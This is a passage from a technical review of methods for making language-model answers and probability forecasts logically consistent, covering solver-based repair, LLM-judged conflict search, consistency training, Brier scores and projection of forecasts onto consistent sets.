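Many of the consistent sets must still contain errors. If each answer were right 85% of the time, independently of the others, only 0.85⁵ ≈ 44% of five-question sets would be entirely correct. A wrong answer can pass because the solver only tests whether the answer is compatible with the premises. For example, "Ann came" is compatible with the premise "Ann or Ben came", but the right label is "unknown".

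### Time and computation

The vote generated about 20 times as much text as a single run of the same kind, but it took less than three times as long as a direct answer. This is probably because a graphics processor can add a token to each of 20 texts in one step, which takes much less than 20 times as long as adding a token to one text.

Relative time therefore understates the advantage of check-and-repair. Each question needs one call to answer and another to extract the commitment, and Salla and colleagues report about 0.3 repair calls per question. The total is about 2.3 model calls, compared with 20 for the vote, so the difference is larger for someone who pays by the token than for someone waiting for the answer.

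### Weak points in the evidence

Two annotators checked a sample of the extracted commitments and found about 92% correct. If errors at that rate were independent, about a third of five-question sets would contain at least one incorrect commitment. Salla and colleagues say every extraction failure in their sample led to a cautious "unknown". That is plausible when the solver can't parse a formula, but a formula that parses despite a missing fact or the wrong sign could create a false conflict or hide a real one.

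The fallback to "unknown" also makes consistency easy to achieve, as labelling every pair of events "vague" would. An "unknown" answer counts as consistent even when the statement follows directly from the model's other answers. Salla and colleagues checked whether "unknown" was overused and found that its share of answers stayed between 16% and 19% for the two models they report.

Those figures are hard to reconcile with the gains from checking alone. In a second set of results for DeepSeek-R1, check-only raised the share of consistent sets from 62% to 92%, so the software must have removed a commitment from at least 30% of the sets. With about five questions per set, that is roughly 6% of all answers. If each of those answers became "unknown", the share of "unknown" answers should have risen by about six points, but it rose by only one. The software dropping some commitments without changing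 the answers would explain the gap, but then the answers a user sees could still contradict one another.

The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1's direct answers also differs between the two sets of results, at 80% in the first and 68% in the second. With check-and-repair, it scored 85% and 71%. Qwen2.5-72B's direct answers scored 79% and 65%. The paper doesn't explain these differences, so comparisons within one set of results are more reliable than any single score.

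The researchers reserved only 39 case files, a tenth of the total, for testing. These would contain about 1,250 questions. Even if the questions were independent, the standard error of each accuracy score would be about one percentage point, as large as the gap between voting and check-and-repair. Questions about the same case file are related, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The solver needs a formal version of the premises. The benchmark includes one for every case file, but a hospital or law firm would have to create its own. Once the premises and the question are both in formal language, a solver can answer without the model's judgement. The premises entail a statement if adding its negation to them makes them unsatisfiable. Comparing the repair method with this simpler one would show how much the model's answers contribute.

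### Voting only among compatible answers

Salla and colleagues also describe a way to combine voting with the solver, though they report no results for it. For each question, the system samples several answers, discards those that conflict with the answers it has already accepted, and takes a vote among the rest.

The result can depend on the order of the questions. Suppose that, under the premises, exactly one of Ann and Ben came, and that each question is run 20 times. "Ann came" gets 11 true answers and 9 false, while "Ben came" gets 19 true and 1 false.

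| Question asked first | First result | Answers left for the second question | Final answer | Total votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did Ann come? | Yes, by 11 to 9 | 1 of 20 | Only Ann came | 12 of 40 |
| Did Ben come? | Yes, by 19 to 1 | 9 of 20 | Only Ben came | 28 of 40 |

Asking about Ann first lets a narrow majority overrule a nearly unanimous one. A MaxSAT solver that weighed all 40 votes at once would find that only Ben came, regardless of which question came first. Starting with the most one-sided question gives the same result here, but it can fail when several later answers together outweigh the first.

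Check-and-repair has a milder form of this problem because it tends to keep earlier commitments, so an early mistake can force later answers to change. Letting the system withdraw earlier commitments made little difference. On average across the five models, accuracy rose from 80% to 81%, and the share of consistent sets rose from 89% to 91%.

### Using a language model as the judge

Claims from news articles or retrieved documents rarely come with a formal version, so He and colleagues instead ask a language model whether a group of claims is consistent, and try to keep the largest consistent group.

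Even with a perfect judge, this can take exponentially many queries. Suppose that any 14 of 30 claims are compatible, any 16 conflict, and exactly one of the 155 million possible groups of 15 is compatible. Testing a wrong group of 15 rules out only that group, so the search might have to test almost all 155 million.

Finding one minimal inconsistent subset takes much less computation. He et al. use QuickXplain, a divide-and-conquer algorithm from 2004. Suppose claims 2 and 7 out of eight conflict. Neither half of the list, 1–4 or 5–8, contains both claims, so testing the halves separately would miss the conflict. QuickXplain keeps claims 5–8 in every query while it narrows the first half down to claim 2. It then keeps claim 2 in every query while it narrows the second half down to claim 7.

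QuickXplain finds a conflict of k claims among N using a number of queries roughly proportional to k log N. To find one conflicting pair among 30 claims, any method needs at least nine queries in the worst case, because there are 435 possible pairs and eight yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 2⁸ = 256. Checking every pair would take up to 435 queries.

After the full method, QXR, finds a conflict, it removes one of the conflicting claims and has the judge check the remaining claims. It repeats this until the judge finds no conflict. When it finds several conflicts at once, it looks for a small set of claims that includes at least one from each conflict.

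He and colleagues compared QXR with a single request for the largest consistent group. They built sets of about 30 claims from two fact-checking collections, VitaminC and FEVER, and included known contradictions. F1 here compares the claims each method kept with those it should have kept.

| Judge | VitaminC, one request | VitaminC, QXR | FEVER, one request | FEVER, QXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.1 | 97.6 | 98.9 | 96.4 |
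| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.2 | 96.6 | 94.4 | 96.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.7 | 98.1 | 89.7 | 98.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.4 | 97.5 | 97.6 | 98.5 |

Most models deleted too many claims when given a single request. On VitaminC, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 62% of the claims it should have kept, compared with 96% under QXR. QXR had no advantage when a model already did well with one request, as Opus did on FEVER. In a further test on conflicting retrieved documents, QXR improved F1 for four of five models but lowered Sonnet 4.5's from 88.2 to 87.0.

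QXR depends on many judgements, and the researchers asked for each one only once. With four conflicts per set and ten queries per conflict, a judge that was right 95% of the time would make at least one mistake in 87% of sets. QXR can delete a valid claim if the judge wrongly answers "inconsistent", and it can stop searching too early if the judge wrongly answers "consistent". The high scores suggest that the judges erred less often than this or that many of their errors did no harm.

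The tests provide little evidence about conflicts that pairwise checks would miss, because every planted conflict in VitaminC involved just two claims and the researchers did not run a pairwise method for comparison. Their scoring also accepts any repair that deletes the fewest claims, so if two claims contradict each other, keeping the false one scores as well as keeping the true one. He and colleagues warn that automatic deletion may suppress valid minority evidence.

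### Training a model to obey the rules

Instead of repairing answers afterwards, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, trained models to give consistent answers in the first place. Their training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that a rule holds. For the rule "if an albatross is a bird, it is an animal", let p₁ be the model's probability that an albatross is a bird and p₂ its probability that an albatross is an animal. If the model judges the two separately, the rule holds with probability

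1 − p₁(1 − p₂).

With p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.3, this is 0.37. Raising p₂ to 0.9 increases it to 0.91, but lowering p₁ to 0.1 increases it to 0.93. The model could therefore become consistent by answering that an albatross is not a bird. To prevent this, the training also includes the correct answer to the first question.

On the BeliefBank questions, the trained version of Macaw had an F1 of 96 and a consistency of 99%, compared with 91 and 91% for ConCoRD. Not counting training, it took 2,405 seconds to answer them, compared with 3,669 for ConCoRD. When the training data included three-quarters of the available facts, ordinary training on the correct answers did about as well.

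Calanzone and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on rules about both implication and negation, which raised its average over six measures of accuracy and consistency from 0.41 to 0.80. When they trained it on implications alone, its answers satisfied 99% of the implications that applied to them, but it gave the same answer to a statement and its negation 99% of the time. Training on one kind of rule sometimes helped with another. For example, training on negation alone raised the model's consistency with reversed implications, such as "if it is not an animal, it is not a bird", from 47% to 72%. Training cannot guarantee that a new set of answers will be free of contradictions, but a solver can still check the trained model's answers.

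## Making probability forecasts agree with one another

A model can express uncertainty by giving a probability instead of a true-or-false answer, but probabilities can also contradict one another. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) imagine a system that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning an election by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Every win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%, so at least one of these forecasts must be wrong.

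Probabilities have to obey the following rules, among others:

- *Negation*: the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1.
- *Partition*: if exactly one of several outcomes must happen, their probabilities add up to 1.
- *Nesting*: a narrower event is never more likely than a broader event that includes it.

A set of forecasts is consistent if a single set of probabilities for the possible outcomes produces every forecast. In the election, the outcomes are a win by at least 5%, a win by at least 1% but less than 5%, and anything else. Forecasts of 0.40 for a win by at least 1% and 0.50 for a win by at least 5% would require the middle outcome to have a probability of 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10, which is impossible.

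### The Brier score

The *Brier score* of a forecast p is (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score for a set of forecasts is usually the average of their individual scores, and lower is better. Always answering 0.5 gives a score of 0.25.

If an event has a true probability q, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term comes from chance, and no forecast can reduce it. The first term is smallest when p equals q, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) contrast the Brier score with a score based on the absolute error |p − y|. Someone who believes an event has a probability of 0.6 would improve their expected absolute error from 0.48 to 0.47 by announcing 0.65, but this would worsen their expected Brier score from 0.24 to 0.2425.

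### Testing forecasts before the outcome is known

Consistency checks can evaluate forecasts before the outcomes are known, which Brier scores cannot. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested models with ten rules, including negation and nesting. It measured inconsistency by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. Suppose a model gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning the same election. A trader sells one contract on each party for $0.60, promising to pay $1 if that party wins. The trader receives $1.20 and pays out at most $1, so the profit is at least $0.20.

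Paleka and colleagues used a more elaborate market in which prices follow a logarithmic rule. For an event with forecast p and its negation with forecast q, the guaranteed profit is

−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

The measure is zero when p and q add up to 1. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 score 0.010, while forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 score 0.057, although both sums differ from 1 by 0.10. The measure is stricter near 0 and 1, where a small difference in probability can matter more.

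The researchers asked about each event separately and counted a score of at least 0.01 as a violation. On questions from prediction markets, OpenAI's o1-mini violated the negation rule in 58% of tests. It gave clearly different forecasts for two wordings of the same question in 56% and rated a narrower event as clearly more likely than a broader one in 27%.

Newer models still give inconsistent forecasts. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, about 14 related events concerning a stock's return on the next trading day. They measured inconsistency by adjusting the 14 forecasts to be consistent while keeping the largest change to any one forecast as small as possible. That largest change averaged 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B, the most consistent model, and 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2, the least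 consistent. Irrelevant remarks, such as a note that the user's phone battery was at 70%, could make the forecasts less consistent.

In both studies, more consistent models tended to have better Brier scores. Paleka and colleagues found correlations of 0.62 and 0.49 between inconsistency and the Brier score on two sets of questions. The link may exist partly because stronger models do better on both measures. Not every rule was informative. For the negation rule alone, the correlation was 0.60 on one set and −0.36 on the other.

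Paleka and colleagues also tested whether making a model more consistent would improve its forecasts. Their ArbitrageForecaster generates related questions and adjusts the answers until a trader can no longer guarantee a profit by betting against them. This made GPT-4o-mini more consistent on the rules the method enforced, but did not reliably improve its consistency on other rules or its accuracy.

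Consistent forecasts can be less accurate than an uninformative guess. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, describes a forecaster who predicts a fair coin toss by randomly announcing either 0.3 for heads and 0.7 for tails, or the reverse. The forecasts always add up to 1, but their expected Brier score is 0.29, which is worse than the 0.25 from always saying 0.5.

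### Projecting forecasts onto the consistent set

A developer could repair the election forecasts by raising the first to 0.50 or lowering the second to 0.40, but either choice assumes that one forecast is better than the other. *Projection* instead replaces a set of probabilities with the nearest consistent set, where distance is usually the sum of the squared changes. Here it gives 0.45 for both events.

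Suppose the true probabilities are 0.40 for a win by at least 1% and 0.30 for a win by at least 5%.

| Event | Truth | Original forecast | Squared error | After projection | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins by at least 1% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.0000 | 0.45 | 0.0025 |
| Wins by at least 5% | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.0400 | 0.45 | 0.0225 |
| Total | | | 0.0400 | | 0.0250 |

Projection makes the forecast that was already exact less accurate, but it reduces the total squared error from 0.040 to 0.025. If the true probabilities were 0.50 and 0.40 instead, projection would improve both forecasts and reduce the total from 0.020 to 0.005.

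The same holds for Brier scores, whoever wins.

| Election result | Total Brier score, original | Total Brier score, after projection |
|---|---|---|
| Wins by at least 5% | 0.610 | 0.605 |
| Wins by at least 1% but less than 5% | 0.610 | 0.505 |
| Anything else | 0.410 | 0.405 |

### Why the total error cannot rise

The proof depends on the consistent set being *convex*, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Each possible election result gives a pair of outcomes: (1, 1) for a win by at least 5%, (1, 0) for a narrower win of at least 1%, and (0, 0) for anything else. The consistent forecasts are all the weighted averages of these pairs, and they form a triangle.

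Let f be the original forecasts, g their projection, and t the truth, each treated as a point with one coordinate per event. Write ‖f − g‖² for the sum of the squared differences. For any ε between 0 and 1, the point g + ε(t − g) lies on the line between g and t, so it is consistent too. It can't be closer to f than g is, because g is the nearest consistent point:

‖f − g − ε(t − g)‖² ≥ ‖f − g‖².

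Expanding the left side and rearranging gives

2(f − g)·(t − g) ≤ ε‖t − g‖²,

where the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. This holds however small ε is, so (f − g)·(t − g) cannot be positive. Therefore

‖f − t‖² = ‖f − g‖² + ‖g − t‖² − 2(f − g)·(t − g) ≥ ‖f − g‖² + ‖g − t‖².

Projection reduces the total squared error by at least the squared distance it moves the forecasts, which is 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005 in the election example. This holds whether the truth t is the unknown probabilities or the actual outcomes, because both lie in the consistent set. Every row of the second table therefore improves by at least 0.005.

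Predd and colleagues prove a more general result for every scoring rule that, like the Brier score, rewards honest forecasts. For any inconsistent set of forecasts, some consistent set gets a better total score whatever happens. If a set is already consistent, no other set is guaranteed to score at least as well.

The guarantee covers only the total, so one forecast can get worse if others improve by more. Kato proves that no repair made without outcome data can guarantee that an individual question's Brier score won't get worse, unless the question's answer is certain in advance. This is because the original forecast may already be right, in which case any change makes it worse.

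The consistency rules must also be correct. Suppose three candidates have true chances of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and a developer leaves out the third. If the forecasts for the other two are correct, forcing them to add up to 1 raises each to 0.50 and increases their total squared error, measured against the true chances, from zero to 0.005.

A forecast with a better Brier score can still lead to worse decisions. *Probability Contracts* (2026) studies models that answer the same question in two formats. Averaging the two answers projects them onto the set where they are equal, and gives a better expected Brier score than choosing one at random. But for a decision-maker who can act on a forecast or defer at a fixed cost, averaging led to higher losses than a random choice in 3 of 20 combinations of model and cost. The Brier score averages over all such costs, so a forecast can improve overall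 and still do worse at a particular cost.

### Why the guarantee fails for labels

The guarantee does not hold for the discrete optimisation problem of choosing labels for events, because no label lies halfway between "before" and "after". Suppose the true order is A, B, C, and a model answers A before B, B before C, and C before A. If 1 means true and 0 means false for "A before B", "B before C" and "A before C", the model's answers are (1, 1, 0) and the truth is (1, 1, 1), so the squared distance between them is 1.

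As in the earlier example of this circle, two of the three possible repairs leave two labels wrong instead of one. One of these gives the order C, A, B, or (1, 0, 0), whose squared distance from the truth is 2.

If fractions were allowed, projection would give (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), whose squared distance from the truth is 2/3. That is an improvement, as the proof guarantees, but rounding each number to the nearest label brings back the original contradiction, (1, 1, 0).

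Some probability rules also define non-convex sets of forecasts. Under one rule that Paleka and colleagues tested, the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A must equal the probability of both. The forecasts 0.2, 0.8 and 0.16 obey this rule, and so do 0.8, 0.2 and 0.16. Their averages, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.16, break it because 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. *Forecast reconciliation with non-linear constraints* (2025) shows that, under such curved constraints, adjusting forecasts is guaranteed to improve them only if the truth lies within a certain region.

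### What averaging preserves

Averaging the probabilities from several runs preserves the negation, partition and nesting rules if every run obeys them. For example, if the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1 in each run, their averages also add up to 1. Similarly, the average probability of a narrower event can't exceed that of the broader event containing it if no run rates the narrower event as more likely.

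Majority votes lack this property, since they can form cycles. In the earlier example with seven runs, A came before B in 5/7 of the runs, B before C in 5/7, and A before C in 3/7. These shares are consistent as probabilities because they come from a mixture of three possible orders. The contradiction appears only when each share is turned into a label by majority vote.

*Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) notes that geometric averages of forecasts can break the rules of probability unless they are rescaled. For example, if one run gives an event and its negation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives 0.5 and 0.5, the geometric averages are 0.67 and 0.22, which add up to 0.89 instead of 1.

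Averaging also doesn't guarantee consistency when a developer asks about each event in a separate prompt, because no single run then contains a consistent set of forecasts. As with majority votes, more runs cannot remove a contradiction between the model's typical answers, such as probabilities of 0.40 for a win by at least 1% and 0.50 for a win by at least 5%.

Andrews and Sarkar found that averaging five runs made GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts only slightly more consistent, because 95% of its answers were identical in all five. Asking about all 14 events in one prompt removed nearly all the inconsistency, leaving about as much as rounding could explain.

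Partial sets of forecasts cause the same problem even if each set is consistent. In *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues describe three judges who each forecast two of the three events p, q, and "p and q".

| Event | Alice | Bob | Chris | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.75 | 0.60 | – | 0.675 |
| q | 0.20 | – | 0.00 | 0.10 |
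| p and q | – | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

None of the judges contradicts themselves, but the averages make "p and q" more likely than q alone.

Projection can make the averaged forecasts consistent. Finding the exact projection is NP-hard in general, because even checking whether forecasts are consistent can be as hard as solving a satisfiability problem. The algorithm in *Scalable Algorithms*, from around 2006, instead projects the forecasts for one small group of related events at a time, cycling through the groups repeatedly. No step can raise the total Brier score. For stock forecasts by 47 business students, the average Brier score was 0.309 for the original forecasts, 0.286 after averaging across students, and 0.245 when the algorithm combined averaging with projection.

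### Reconciling forecasts by reading the reasoning

Projection treats a well-researched forecast and a careless one alike. Yuan and colleagues argue that a model's written reasoning can help tell them apart. In the election example, the reasoning for one forecast might focus on party politics and the other on polls. A model that reads both can weigh all the evidence before revising either number.

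They tested this on ForecastBench, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions from prediction markets and public datasets. Their method has the following steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.7 writes related questions for each original question: its negation, a chain of narrower and broader events and, where possible, alternatives that form a partition with it. Another check by a language model removes faulty ones. The resulting groups average 7.2 questions, including the original.
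2. GPT-5.1 searches the web and forecasts each question separately, giving its reasons. The search excludes prediction markets and anything published after the question's release.
3. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, reads all the questions, forecasts and reasoning in the group. The revised forecast is the probability it gives to answering "yes" rather than "no".

The researchers trained the smaller model on past questions with a penalty made of three roughly equal parts: the Brier score on the original questions, the violations of the rules, and the squared distance from GPT-5.1's forecasts. The test set had 243 market questions and 1,344 dataset questions, all released after the smaller model, and the results weight the two groups equally.

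GPT-5.1's original forecasts had a Brier score of 0.152. The table shows how each method changed that score and the violations. "Partition violations" here include violations of the negation rule.

| Method | Brier score | Partition violations | Nesting violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten runs | −6.57% | −41.54% | −53.45% |
| Projection | −2.79% | −100% | −100% |
| Untrained model reconciler | +3.98% | −100% | −100% |
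| Trained model reconciler | −9.32% | −86.12% | −82.52% |

The untrained reconciler was GPT-5.1, which was given the questions, the original forecasts and the rules, but not the reasoning behind the forecasts. Its adjusted forecasts satisfied every rule but were less accurate than the originals. Projection's were just as consistent and slightly more accurate than the originals. Projection's guarantee doesn't cover this comparison, because the guarantee applies to the total error over the whole group, while the Brier score here counts only the original question, about one in seven of the forecasts that projection adjusted.

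The trained reconciler had the lowest Brier score. The improvement was statistically significant compared with projection and the untrained reconciler, but not compared with averaging ten runs (p = 0.21), so its clearer benefit over averaging is consistency. For partitions with at least three outcomes, the root-mean-square gap between the sum of GPT-5.1's probabilities and 1 was about 0.47. The trained reconciler reduced this gap to about 0.15, which is still a noticeable contradiction.

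### Where the improvement came from

Yuan and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the method.

| Version | Brier score | Partition violations |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.32% | −86.12% |
| Without the reasoning | −2.67% | −81.72% |
| Without the training penalty for violations | −9.69% | −51.68% |
| With ten runs of one question instead of related questions | −8.88% | −57.75% |
| With untrained GPT-5.1 as the reconciler | −5.83% | −18.26% |

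Without the reasoning, the model became almost as consistent as before, but most of the accuracy gain disappeared. The remaining gain was about the same as the gain from projection.

Removing the penalty for violations, or replacing the related questions with repeated runs of the original one, did not significantly change the Brier score, so consistency probably contributed little to the accuracy gain. Most of the gain seems to come from training a model on known outcomes to read the forecaster's reasoning, which works nearly as well when all the reasoning concerns a single question. The related questions and the penalty made the forecasts consistent.

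The last row differs from the untrained reconciler in the earlier table because GPT-5.1 could read the reasoning here and had no list of rules to satisfy. GPT-5.1 improved accuracy but left most of the contradictions. Its Brier score did not differ significantly from the trained model's (p = 0.17).

### Costs and limits

Forecasting one question with this method takes about seven runs of GPT-5.1 with web search, compared with ten for the average. It also needs models to write and check the related questions, and a call to the trained reconciler. Revising the forecasts for the whole group takes one reconciler call per question, while averaging ten runs of every question would take about 72 runs of GPT-5.1. Projection needs the same seven forecasts, and its calculation takes little computation for a group of this size.

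Training requires past questions with known outcomes. Yuan and colleagues say they could not apply the method to large numbers of related forecasts because of cost and running time. The method also handles only the negation, partition and nesting rules, and someone has to specify which events are related. This was easy in their tests because the related questions were written to fit the rules. They manually checked 150 groups that the automatic check had approved and found no errors, but relationships between questions from different sources may be harder to identify.

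The trained reconciler cannot guarantee consistency. A developer who needs that guarantee could add a final step that projects the revised forecasts onto the set of consistent forecasts. If the rules are correct, this would remove the remaining violations without raising the group's total squared error, although the forecast for the original question could still get worse.
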